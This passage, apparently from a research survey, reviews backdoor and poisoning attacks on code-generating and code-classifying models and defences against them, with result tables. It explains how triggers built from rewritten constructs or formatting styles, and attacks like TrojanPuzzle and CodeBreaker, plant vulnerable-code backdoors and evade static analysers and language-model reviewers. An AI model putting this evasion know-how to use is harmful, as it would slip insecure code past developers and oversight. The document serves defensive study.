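| Defect detection | 95.67% | 9.15% | 96.55% | 12.23% |
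| Clone detection | 100% | 5.32% | 93.64% | 7.45% |
| Code search | 94.06% | 5.99% | 94.31% | 6.32% |
| Code repair | 96.19% | 1.12% | 95.23% | 2.17% |
| Average | 96.48% | 5.40% | 94.93% | 7.05% |

They also tested a trigger that occurs in 61% of the Python snippets in CodeSearchNet. It kept perplexity low, but the backdoor worked poorly because the model had already learned to connect the token with many different outputs. If this holds generally, an attacker can't get an effective backdoor past the filter just by choosing a common token.

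The recall figures are encouraging but come from a weak test. The attacks chose triggers that CodeBERT scores as natural, whereas the filter uses a 4-gram model. Sun and colleagues had already shown that the two models disagree about which tokens are unnatural, and that CodeBERT is barely sensitive to a trigger. An attacker who knew the defence would target the 4-gram model and also try to keep the summed scores low, which neither attack did.

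Even a recall of 94.06% may leave enough poisoned samples to plant the backdoor. Poisoning 1% of the code-search dataset's 251,820 samples gives about 2,518 poisoned ones, and about 150 of those would remain after filtering. Sun and colleagues don't report the success rate of either attack, before or after filtering, so it isn't clear whether 150 would be enough.

### Looking for tokens that sway the model

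Li and colleagues thought that a careful attacker could make a trigger look natural. Their filter, CodeDetector, therefore measures how much tokens influence the model's answer, because a trigger has to change that answer however natural it looks.

The defender trains a model on the suspect data and then uses integrated gradients, a method for working out how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. If x is the input in numerical form, x′ a neutral baseline such as a blank input, and F the model's score for its prediction, the contribution of part i is

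(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The method moves from the blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how sensitive the score is to part i at each step. CodeDetector then scales these results within each sample and keeps the tokens whose scaled result is above 0.5.

Many of these tokens are influential for good reasons, so there is a second step. The defender inserts each one into every sample of a test set and measures the model's performance again. If performance was p before and pᵢ afterwards, CodeDetector treats the token as a trigger when

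(p − pᵢ)/p ≥ 0.3,

and discards all training samples that contain it. If no token passes, it declares the dataset clean, which KillBadCode can't do.

In tests by Li and colleagues with 2% of the data poisoned, the method caught every poisoned sample for four of the five kinds of trigger. Between 74% and 99.5% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, which implies that it discarded fewer than 1% of the clean samples. It did much worse when a language model had written a different trigger for each program. It then caught 41% of the poisoned samples, and 38% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

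Sun and colleagues judged CodeDetector far less favourably. They poisoned a clone-detection dataset with dead-code triggers that varied from sample to sample, then inserted the tokens of one trigger individually. The complete trigger ruined the model's performance, but the most harmful single token lowered its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by only 0.01. No token's effect came near the threshold, so CodeDetector would have classified the dataset as clean.

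The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Several of Li and colleagues' triggers also had multiple tokens, but they contained distinctive invented names, which seem to have been enough to make them detectable. Sun and colleagues' example had only common tokens. Sun and colleagues also had to reimplement CodeDetector from its description because, they write, its code wasn't public and its authors hadn't answered their emails. They left the CodeDetector results out of their paper because nobody had verified the reimplementation. Yet Li and colleagues write that the code is public and give an address for it.

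The threshold may be part of the problem. In the defect-detection benchmark that all these researchers use, 1,255 of the 2,732 test functions are defective. A perfect trigger makes the model call every function non-defective, which is correct for the other 54%. The poisoned CodeBERT models in Li and colleagues' tests were about 63% accurate, so a perfect trigger would lower accuracy by only about 14% in relative terms, less than half the drop that the default threshold requires. Sun and colleagues say they tried other thresholds and still had poor results with complex triggers.

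### Hiding parts of the input

A defender can also test how parts of a single input influence a finished model. Hussain and colleagues proposed an occlusion-based method for this, called OSeqL, in 2023. The defender makes copies of the input with parts of the code left out and runs the suspect model on each. If the prediction changes sharply only when a particular line is missing, that line is probably the trigger. The method needs no training data, but it works only on models that assign labels and only on triggers that occupy whole lines.

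Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, extended the approach to renamed identifiers and to models that write code. Their method masks each identifier and each statement in turn, replacing it with placeholders, and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. (For generated code, the confidence is an average over the output tokens.) If Iᵢ is the size of the change for element i, the method computes

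Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ) and H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ.

The entropy H is high when many parts of the program affect the model's answer about equally, as they tend to in clean code, and lower when one part dominates. If H is below a threshold, CodePurify replaces the dominant part with a substitute that CodeBERT predicts from the context, then runs the model on the repaired program.

Mu and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The table gives the average attack success rate and leaves OSeqL blank where it doesn't apply.

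| Task and model | No defence | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 74.5% | 63.8% | 44.2% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 64.2% | 74.8% | 4.3% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 96.7% | 57.3% | 18.0% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 95.6% | 57.3% | 16.9% |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 47.6% | – | 2.4% |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 59.7% | – | 2.6% |

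OSeqL's averages combine moderate success against dead code, where the rate fell to between 10% and 76%, with near-total failure against renamed identifiers, where it stayed at 89% or higher. CodePurify did well on both and lowered the models' accuracy on clean inputs by less than 1.5 percentage points. ONION harmed performance much more, reducing CodeBERT's BLEU score on program repair from 83 to 48.

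Two of CodePurify's numbers are puzzling. The 4.3% for CodeT5 in defect detection looks too low, because a model with 60% accuracy on clean functions should miss more than 4% of the defective ones even without an attack. The substituted code may be pushing CodeT5 towards the label "defective", which would count as a successful defence without restoring normal behaviour. Mu and colleagues also recommend a threshold of 0.1 for defenders who have no clean data to tune it on. With the formula as printed, H can't fall below about 0.58 for a program with two or more elements, so that threshold would never flag anything. The software presumably scales the scores differently.

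Leaving out parts of the method showed how closely it depends on the form of the trigger. Without statement masking, the method lost much of its effect against dead code, and without identifier masking it was nearly useless against renaming. Mu and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it, such as one who spread the trigger over several statements so that masking any one of them made little difference.

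### Triggers with no token to remove

All these defences treat a trigger as a removable piece of text, but they rely on different properties of it. KillBadCode needs the same unusual token to recur across the poisoned samples. CodeDetector needs a token that can sway the model on its own. OSeqL and CodePurify work even if the trigger is neither unusual nor repeated, but they need a single line, identifier or statement whose removal changes the model's answer. If the trigger is the way the whole program is written, no part of the program has to meet any of these conditions.

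Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) made triggers by rewriting ordinary constructs in a less common form with the same meaning (*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*). With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack on CodeBERT had a success rate between 93% and 99.7% across four tasks. With 1% poisoned, the success rate ranged from 70% in defect detection to 98% in code repair.

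Ye and colleagues tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer detection methods that also use internal activations. Average recall across the four for restructured code was 18% on CodeT5 and 21% on StarCoder, a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 52% to 66% for triggers that insert or rename something. Two groups of ten participants with computer science backgrounds also found fewer of the restructured samples (42% and 50%) than of those with dead code (92% and 100%).

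They didn't test any of the token-based defences, so the claim that restructuring would get past them is an inference, though a fairly strong one for most patterns. The tokens in a restructured loop are ordinary, and deleting one usually breaks the code, which raises perplexity. But some patterns change how names are written, and those might leave a recurring token for KillBadCode to find.

The restructured code does have to be rare in some way. Ye and colleagues found that when a pattern already occurred in 60% of the clean samples, the average attack success rate fell below 50%. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' result for their everyday token. It suggests that naturalness is still useful to measure, but that defenders should count constructs as well as tokens. Ye and colleagues recommend recording which styles are normal in a training corpus and looking for departures from them, but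 they haven't tested this as a defence.

They did test the simpler remedy of rewriting all the training code in one style, but its effect depended entirely on which style the defender chose. For one trigger at 5% poisoning, the attack success rate without a defence was 89%. It fell to 7% when the style replaced the trigger with another variant of the same construct, stayed at 89% when the style concerned a different construct, and rose to 99% when the style was the trigger itself. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to standardise every construct that could serve as one and avoid choosing the attacker's variant.

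Rewriting the code with a general language model needs no such list, but it only partly worked. Across ten models, rewriting destroyed 48% to 77% of the restructured triggers (63% on average), compared with 78% to 100% of the inserted or renamed ones. If 5% of a dataset is poisoned, removing 63% of the triggers leaves about 1.8% of the samples with intact triggers, and 1% was enough for a 70% attack success rate in defect detection. Ye and colleagues also consider this rewriting too expensive for datasets with millions of samples.

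Formatting can also be a trigger. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained models to write vulnerable Python when the code in the prompt follows a particular formatting style, which many developers' editors apply automatically. In this scenario the attacker trains and publishes the model, so filtering the user's own training data would not catch the poison. The user could still run an input check such as CodePurify, but masking one statement leaves the formatting of the others unchanged.

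A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder produced the planted vulnerability in 67% to 95% of completions, depending on the type of vulnerability, when the trigger was present in test code generated by a language model. Without the trigger, it did so in 3% to 25%. On randomly chosen real scripts in the trigger style, the share ranged from 1% for database injection to 83% for cross-site scripting, so the attack is much less reliable on ordinary code than the headline figure of 95% suggests.

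Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues tried several mitigations. Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. SVEN, which adds a specially trained prefix to the prompt, reduced the attack success rate to about 20%, but the share of the output that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. On a smaller model, further training on 8,000 secure scripts left the rate between 60% and 98%. BEEAR, a retraining method that assumes triggers shift a model's representations in a consistent way, left it between 58% and 93%. (The text says it stayed above 80% for every vulnerability, which the paper's own figures contradict.)

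Altering parts of the formatting weakened the backdoor somewhat, until the attacker also trained the model on altered styles. Reformatting the whole prompt might work better, since the model behaved almost normally on real code without the trigger style. But as with Ye and colleagues' imposed styles, a defender who doesn't know the trigger could choose a formatter that activates the backdoor.

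## Screening code with static analysis and language-model reviewers

An attack that aims to make a model write insecure code has to include insecure code, even if its trigger is as inconspicuous as a formatting style. Static analysis checks for that code regardless of the trigger, so in principle it works against both backdoors and trigger-free poisoning.

### How a static analyser reads a program

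Bandit, a free static analyser for Python, parses a file into an abstract syntax tree without running it, then applies a set of security rules to the tree. One rule might flag calls to MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure. Semgrep, another free tool, compares source code with a library of patterns for known unsafe practices.

Some flaws only show up when the analyser connects distant parts of a program. CodeQL can look for these with data-flow queries. A query specifies sources, such as a web form that strangers can fill in, and sinks, such as a command sent to a database. CodeQL traces how values pass between variables and reports any path from a source to a sink that skips the necessary safety check.

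Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, sorted the static-analysis rules for 247 vulnerabilities into three kinds. Some match strings, such as the name of a weak function. Others check constants, such as a key length or a security setting, and the rest follow data flow. A rule works only if the harmful pattern appears in the part of the file that the analyser parses, and in a form the rule covers. Coverage can be poor even without an attacker. Bandit, for example, had no rule for five of the 15 vulnerability types that Yan, Wang and colleagues studied in detail.

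### Filtering training data and checking suggestions

Developers can run static analysis tools and language-model reviewers on training data or on the code that a model writes. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pattern rules as a common way to remove known exploits and unsafe calls from a training corpus. It also recommends checking a small sample by hand, and notes that the field has no widely adopted standard for this screening.

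Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet and discarded the 6,965 that it flagged, about 6%. Some of these were false alarms, but the dataset was too large to check by hand. They trained one CodeT5 model on all the functions and another on the filtered set, and gave both models tasks that invite insecure code. For a database lookup, only the model trained on the filtered set attempted to build the query safely. Most of the other output was too poor to judge, so Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

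The 6% also shows how much insecure code ordinary programmers write. If an attacker poisoned 0.2% of such a dataset, the alarms from ordinary code would outnumber the poisoned samples by about 30 to one. A static filter could remove the poison without the developer learning that someone had planted it.

Static analysis can miss insecure code that nobody has disguised. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep against trigger-free poisoning, using 1,610 pairs of task descriptions and Python code. Each poisoned sample kept its original description but replaced the secure program with an insecure one that did the same job. Semgrep missed some of the poison and flagged some clean code. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed to isolate the poisoned samples.

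The tools make similar errors on code that models write. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares two of them with a manual review of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The human reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, while Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep's total is close to the reviewers', but its misses and false alarms could be cancelling out. CodeQL must have passed at least about half of the insecure programs, because its total is 19 percentage points higher than the reviewers'.

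Speed matters when a programmer is waiting for a suggestion. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), analysers check a program while the model is still generating it. Bandit and Semgrep each raised the share of secure programs from 54.7% to 62.7%, but Bandit increased generation time by 36% and Semgrep by 288%. CodeQL timed out. With an analyser adapted to unfinished programs, 80.7% of programs were secure and generation took 6.1% longer.

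### Two attacks on static screening

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, started with a version of Schuster and colleagues' attack in which the poisoned files contain the insecure code openly. An existing Semgrep rule found all of these files. They then introduced two attacks, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, which keep the harmful pattern out of the code an analyser parses. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 files, 0.2% of them poisoned, and averaged the results over four vulnerabilities.

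| Attack | Prompts with an insecure suggestion among 10 | Prompts with an insecure suggestion among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 41.88% | 56.88% |
| Covert | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 38.54% |

Getting past the static filter therefore barely reduced Covert's success rate. A text search for the insecure code could still find Covert's samples, but not TrojanPuzzle's, which never contain all of it. TrojanPuzzle's extra concealment halved the success rate at ten suggestions.

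Adding clean data barely weakened the attack. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the dataset to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 or so poisoned ones, TrojanPuzzle still produced insecure code on 20.0% of prompts. Souly and colleagues later found the same pattern for attacks that make a model output gibberish, over a much wider range of dataset sizes.

Before training, a developer can delete whatever the analyser skips, such as comments, so that the model trains only on text the analyser checks. Xia and Alalfi removed comments from the code they trained on. However, removing comments also deprives the model of text that helps it connect code with its purpose.

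Neither attack hides the insecure code once the model writes it, so an output check may still catch it. Aghakhani and colleagues left such checks out of their evaluation because an attacker's target need not be insecure. A cloud provider, for example, could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a competitor's, and no security rule would flag it. This limits static analysis, but it doesn't show that output checks fail against insecure code. David Evans, a co-author, acknowledges in Dark Reading's *Researchers Highlight How Poisoned LLMs Can Suggest Vulnerable Code* (2024) that the work didn't address whether scanners would catch what the model writes.

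Yan, Wang and colleagues tested this and found that output checks caught every insecure suggestion from all three attacks. Their own attack, CodeBreaker, violates the other assumption, that some rule covers the form the insecure code takes. They tuned the code to evade three analysers (Semgrep, Bandit and the commercial Snyk Code), then tested 50 samples of each of the 15 vulnerability types on two more. SonarCloud missed between 94% and 100% of the samples, depending on the type, and CodeQL missed between 62% and 100%, with an average of about 94%.

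The difference also appeared in the trained models' suggestions. In one comparison, the explicit attack produced 154 insecure suggestions out of 400, and a version of CodeBreaker that was also tuned to evade GPT-4 produced 185. Screening caught all of the former and none of the latter.

CodeBreaker was fitted to three analysers but not to CodeQL or SonarCloud, so it is strictly adaptive only against those three. Running a second analyser that the attacker didn't plan for helps a little, but an average catch rate of 6% is far too low to rely on. New rules for the disguised code probably wouldn't help for long, since the attack needed only three to four rounds of rewriting on average to produce ten versions that passed.

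### Asking a language model instead

A language model can review code without a rule for each form of a flaw. The defender asks it what is wrong with a piece of code, and the model may work out what the code does even when the form is unfamiliar. In 2024 this gave little protection against CodeBreaker. Code disguised to evade GPT-4 also got past other models. Of 30 disguised vulnerabilities, Llama-3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25.

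Reviewers from 2025 and 2026 did much better on disguises of the same kind. Yan, who also led the CodeBreaker work, Arora and colleagues needed a reviewer for CodeScan, their scanner for trained models. They used the CodeBreaker procedure to make 300 vulnerable samples, 20 for each of 15 vulnerability types. Half were made to evade static analysis, and the other half to evade GPT-4 as well. Without a hint, the reviewer could report up to three vulnerabilities of any kind. With a hint, it had to decide whether the code contained one named vulnerability, which was always present.

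| Reviewer | Made to evade static analysis: no hint | Made to evade static analysis: hint | Made to evade GPT-4: no hint | Made to evade GPT-4: hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

GPT-5 mini did equally well on both halves, so fitting the code to GPT-4 gave the attacker no extra protection against it. A developer can therefore screen old data again with each new reviewer, while the attacker can't revise files that the developer has already copied. Better reasoning may not fully explain the improvement, though, because Yan, Wang and colleagues published their method in 2024, and later models may have learned about these disguises from their training data.

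The models also miss some vulnerabilities more often than average, and an attacker could choose those. In the set made to evade static analysis, without a hint, GPT-5 mini recognised only four of ten samples of one cross-site scripting flaw, and GPT-5.4 recognised three of ten programs that accept connections on every network interface. A hint naming the vulnerability raised both to ten out of ten, but a defender screening a corpus doesn't know which vulnerability to name and has to ask about each one.

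Since all 300 samples were vulnerable, the test can't measure false alarms. A reviewer that answered "yes" every time would score 100% with the hint. GPT-4's low scores show that it, at least, didn't automatically answer "yes", but the later models' near-perfect scores would be stronger evidence if the test had included harmless code written in the same unusual ways. Yan, Wang and colleagues had already found that such code could mislead GPT-4, which wrongly flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one legitimate but suspicious-looking language feature and 13 of 20 that used another.

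The more serious limitation is that the samples were fixed in advance. Their disguises were fitted to GPT-4, so they test GPT-5 mini only against an unseen attack. An attacker in 2026 can fit the code to GPT-5 mini instead. Yan, Arora and colleagues report one sample, disguised against GPT-5, that neither GPT-5 mini nor the later GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed correctly. One sample is too few to estimate a success rate, but it shows that the 94.67% figure doesn't carry over to an attacker who has access to the same reviewer.

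### False alarms on harmless code

Recent measurements suggest that general-purpose models flag too much code as vulnerable. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates between 15% and 46% for leading models on 150 samples. Its published scores imply that about 52% of the samples were vulnerable, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60%, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7%, and both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 68.7%. A specialised model had a false positive rate of 9.7%, but the paper argues for specialised models, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. The high rates for general models are consistent with *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), which found that a substantial share of the alarms from the open models it tested were false.

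These rates would produce too many false alarms for a human to check. Suppose a corpus has a million files, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a language-model reviewer has GPT-5 mini's recall of 94.67% and a false positive rate of 15%. It would flag 947 poisoned files and 149,850 clean ones, so about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct. Deleting every flagged file would remove 15% of the clean code and still leave 53 poisoned files. The false positive rate could be lower on ordinary repository files than on a benchmark designed to be difficult, but it would have to fall below 0.1% before even half the alarms were correct.

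The open-source project curl closed its bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed bugs below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because they can all make the same mistake. In one case the paper describes, more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to look for errors, agreed that OpenSSL had a flaw, but a single practical test showed that it didn't.

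*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on long files with one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities. Even for the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, the rate of getting a whole file exactly right fell by 30% to 40% as the number of vulnerabilities rose from one to nine. This decline matters less for a training filter, which can discard a file after finding one flaw, than for an output check, where a programmer may fix the reported flaws and keep the planted one.

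### The cost of reviewing a whole corpus

*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* reports that reviewing a file takes 30 to 90 seconds on a local server. At that speed, one server would take about one to three years to review a million files. A developer can split the work among many servers, but the total computing stays the same.

Commercial services are a more realistic option for large corpora. Yan, Arora and colleagues report costs for GPT-5 mini that work out at roughly $0.26 to $1.48 per million tokens, including the reviewer's answers. At those rates, one pass over the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model would cost very roughly $70,000 to $380,000. Asking separately about 15 vulnerabilities, to get the benefit of the hint, would raise this to between $1 million and $6 million. A large company could afford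 that, but most people who fine-tune models on big public datasets could not.

Running a static analyser first and having the language model review only its alarms takes less compute. *QASecClaw* (2026) takes this approach on the grounds that direct review by language models is unreliable. The second review should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch anything the analyser missed, so code disguised like CodeBreaker's would never reach the reviewer.

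Reviewing the model's suggestions also saves money, because the reviewer reads only the code that a programmer is about to use. The defender can switch to a newer reviewer without retraining the model, and a person can examine the few alarms that matter. Evans considers this combined review by people and tools the best hope of catching vulnerabilities, whether they come from a poisoned model or a careless programmer.

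## Scanning a trained model for its hidden target

Reviewing a model's suggestions catches insecure code only as it appears, so the review has to continue for as long as people use the model. Someone who downloads a model, or pays for access to one, may prefer to find out beforehand whether it is poisoned. They usually have no training data to filter and don't know what the trigger might be, but they can run the model as often as they like. A scanner uses this ability to search for the trigger or the target.

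Whether to search for the trigger or the target depends mainly on how many targets are possible. A defect detector has only two labels, so a scanner can try each one as the target and look for a trigger that produces it. A model that writes code has far too many possible outputs for this, and a model with trigger-free poisoning has no trigger to find. For those models, it makes more sense to search for the target.

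### Working backwards to a trigger

Trigger inversion means reconstructing a trigger from a model's behaviour. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, developed a version for code classifiers called EliBadCode. The defender needs the model's weights and about 30 clean samples per label. For each label y, the method searches for a short string of tokens t that minimises the average over clean snippets s of

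L(f(s ⊕ t), y),

where f is the model, L is the loss, and s ⊕ t is the snippet with t put in place of one of its variable or function names. If the search can force one label far more easily than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

The search has four steps:

1. Remove every token that can't be part of a name. For Java, this cuts CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838, which reduces the number of possible five-token triggers by a factor of about 320.
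2. In each clean snippet, mask each name in turn and find the one whose absence changes the model's loss least. Put the candidate trigger there.
3. Start with five random tokens. Use the model's gradients to list 64 promising replacements for each, try 64 random single replacements, and keep the best result. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Discard any token whose removal barely changes the loss.

The second step addresses a problem with all trigger inversion, which is that it can return a blind spot instead of a real trigger. Even a clean classifier has blind spots, which are strings that change its answer when they replace a name it is sensitive to. A real trigger works almost anywhere, so the method searches in a place where the classifier is not sensitive and is less likely to return a blind spot. In one test, this cut the number of rounds needed from 52 to 25.

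EliBadCode correctly classified all 18 backdoored models and all six clean ones, while an older inversion method, DBS, wrongly flagged half of the clean models. Six clean models provide only weak evidence of a low false positive rate, since a method with a true rate as high as 39% would flag none of them one time in 20. It's also unclear how EliBadCode decides whether a classifier with two labels is backdoored. Sun and colleagues write that they run an outlier test on the losses, but two losses are always equally far from their median, so the test can't single out either label.

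The recovered triggers weren't exact copies, but they still helped remove the backdoors. For two fixed-trigger attacks on defect detection, training the model to answer correctly despite the recovered trigger cut the attack success rate from at least 98% to between 0.2% and 3.3%. The same amount of training without the trigger left the rate above 92%. For the program-specific triggers of Yang, Xu and colleagues, the rate fell from about 96% to about 10%.

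Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that the search used five tokens and chose a longer trigger. With ten tokens, the attack's success rate after repair was still only 4.8% in defect detection and 9.2% in clone detection. But the longer triggers all began with the short one that EliBadCode could handle, so finding part of the trigger was enough. A harder test would use a trigger that isn't a name, such as dead code, a restructured loop or a formatting style, because the search can't represent these.

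The method was less effective for code search, where the target is a word in the user's query and the scanner must also find that word. The attacks moved chosen code from the middle of the results to roughly the top tenth, and repair moved it back only to about a quarter of the way down.

Trigger-free poisoning defeats this approach. The model already produces the target for ordinary inputs, so the loss is low whatever string the search adds, and the string it returns is meaningless.

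### From triggers to targets

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *BAIT* why trigger inversion also fails for general language models. LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets. They used four existing methods to optimise the trigger and target jointly, but after 1,000 rounds the loss was still around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target.

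Natural associations between words also make scanning harder. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on trigger inversion, gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive" even without a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) narrows the search by first getting the model to leak poisoned examples it has memorised.

BAIT searches for the target directly, without looking for the trigger. A model that learns to write a target also learns the order of its tokens, so if the defender supplies the first token, the rest tends to follow even when the trigger is absent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models write their targets with abnormally high and consistent confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

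Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model writes the whole target of m tokens when the trigger is present, and β the probability that it writes the right answer to a clean training sample. If ε is the poisoning rate and |V| the size of the vocabulary, the average probability of target token t, given the earlier ones and an arbitrary prompt, satisfies

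Q(t) ≳ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

The last term in the denominator is the chance that clean text leads to the attacker's token. Shen and colleagues assume the target occurs only in poisoned samples, which makes this chance about one in a million. In their example, α is 0.8, β is 0.15, ε is 1% and m is 10, so the bound is about 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth.

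The defender doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. Append the token to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and add the most probable token to the sequence.
3. Repeat until the sequence ends, or until the probabilities are so evenly spread that no continuation stands out.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the sequence's Q-score.

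A high Q-score means the model continues the same way whatever the prompt is about. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if its Q-score is above 0.9.

Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of a token's average probability. In one case the correct second token had a true average probability of 0.68, but estimates from different sets of 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. When the model's predictions are moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore tries several likely tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most certain next prediction. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

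Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 general language models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five adapted inversion methods averaged 0.61. In most of these tests, the target was the same for every prompt. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) has since reported that BAIT missed a previously unseen attack on general language models, in which the backdoor depends on the length of the prompt.

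### Why ordinary code misleads BAIT

BAIT can wrongly flag harmless boilerplate as a target. After the token "month", for instance, a code model may list January, February, March and so on whatever the prompt, which gives the list a high Q-score.

BAIT also misses real targets when the model has learned the structure of the insecure code but adapts the variable and file names to the prompt, which spreads the probability over many tokens. The scan may then stop early or assign a low Q-score.

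The lower bound suggests another reason. Insecure code can easily begin with a common keyword, which breaks the assumption that the target's tokens occur together only in poisoned samples. If the chance of clean code leading to the second token were 1% instead of one in a million, the bound for that token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46.

Yan, Arora and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for 84 poisoned code models, which removes the hardest part of the search, but it recovered the target in only 36. Their own scanner, CodeScan, recovered it in 82.

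### Comparing structure instead of tokens

CodeScan keeps BAIT's idea of trying each possible first token, but it compares the structure of complete pieces of code. It needs only the text that the model writes, so it also works on services that hide their probabilities. It scans for one type of vulnerability at a time:

1. Collect about 20 clean prompts that stop just before the programmer would choose between secure and insecure code.
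2. Append one vocabulary token to every prompt and have the model write up to 60 tokens.
3. Parse each line into an abstract syntax tree and replace variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so that lines with the same structure match.
4. Group the 20 results by the structure of their first line. Keep the dominant group or groups and move on to the next line, until no structure dominates.
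5. Rebuild the code that the results share, choosing each argument by majority vote.
6. Ask a reviewer model, GPT-5 mini, whether this code contains the vulnerability. If it does, flag the model as poisoned. If not, try the next token.

The fifth step is necessary because an argument can be what makes the code insecure, for example by switching off a security check.

To decide whether a structure dominates, CodeScan first compares the two largest groups. If the largest has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the second, the scanner keeps only that group. Otherwise it computes the entropy

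H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of results in group i. With K groups, the entropy can't exceed log₂ K, which it reaches when all the groups are the same size. CodeScan stops if H is above 0.85 log₂ K and otherwise keeps the two largest groups.

Suppose 20 generations fall into groups of 9, 7, 2, 1 and 1. The largest group is only 1.3 times the size of the second, so the entropy decides:

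H = −(0.45 log₂ 0.45 + 0.35 log₂ 0.35 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 1.81.

The cut-off for five groups is 0.85 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.97, so CodeScan keeps both leading groups. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

| Group sizes | Largest ÷ second | H | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 1.97 | Keep the largest |
| 9, 7, 2, 1, 1 | 1.3 | 1.81 | 1.97 | Keep the two largest |
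| 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 2.85 | 2.55 | Stop |
| 11, 9 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | Stop |

The formula gives the last row nearly the highest entropy possible for two groups because the 20 results split almost evenly between two structures. This is odd, since having only two structures looks more suspicious than the second row. CodeScan still passes on any earlier lines that the results had in common, but there are none if the results split on the first line.

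### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on Python models from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. They fine-tuned 84 models of about 7 billion parameters on poisoned data and 27 on clean data, then added six larger poisoned models. The attacks were Covert, TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker and the explicit attack of Schuster and colleagues. Each was tested with and without a trigger, at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The targeted vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and programs that accept connections on every network interface.

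CodeScan's reported average F1 score was about 0.98. Its average false positive rate was 7.41%, compared with 70.37% for BAIT. The evaluation also included BAIT with the reviewer model added, and the reviewer alone without the structural comparison. The counts below are for the smaller models and are calculated from the reported precision, recall and false positive rates.

| Method | Poisoned models with the right target found (of 84) | Clean models flagged (of 27) | Average time |
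|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4 h 32 min |
| BAIT with reviewer | 18 | 0 | 5 h 19 min |
| Reviewer alone | 77 | 3 | 2 h 56 min |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 58 min |

CodeScan also flagged the other three poisoned models, but for the wrong code. It was not given the correct first token, which Yan and colleagues let the other methods use when their scans ran out of time.

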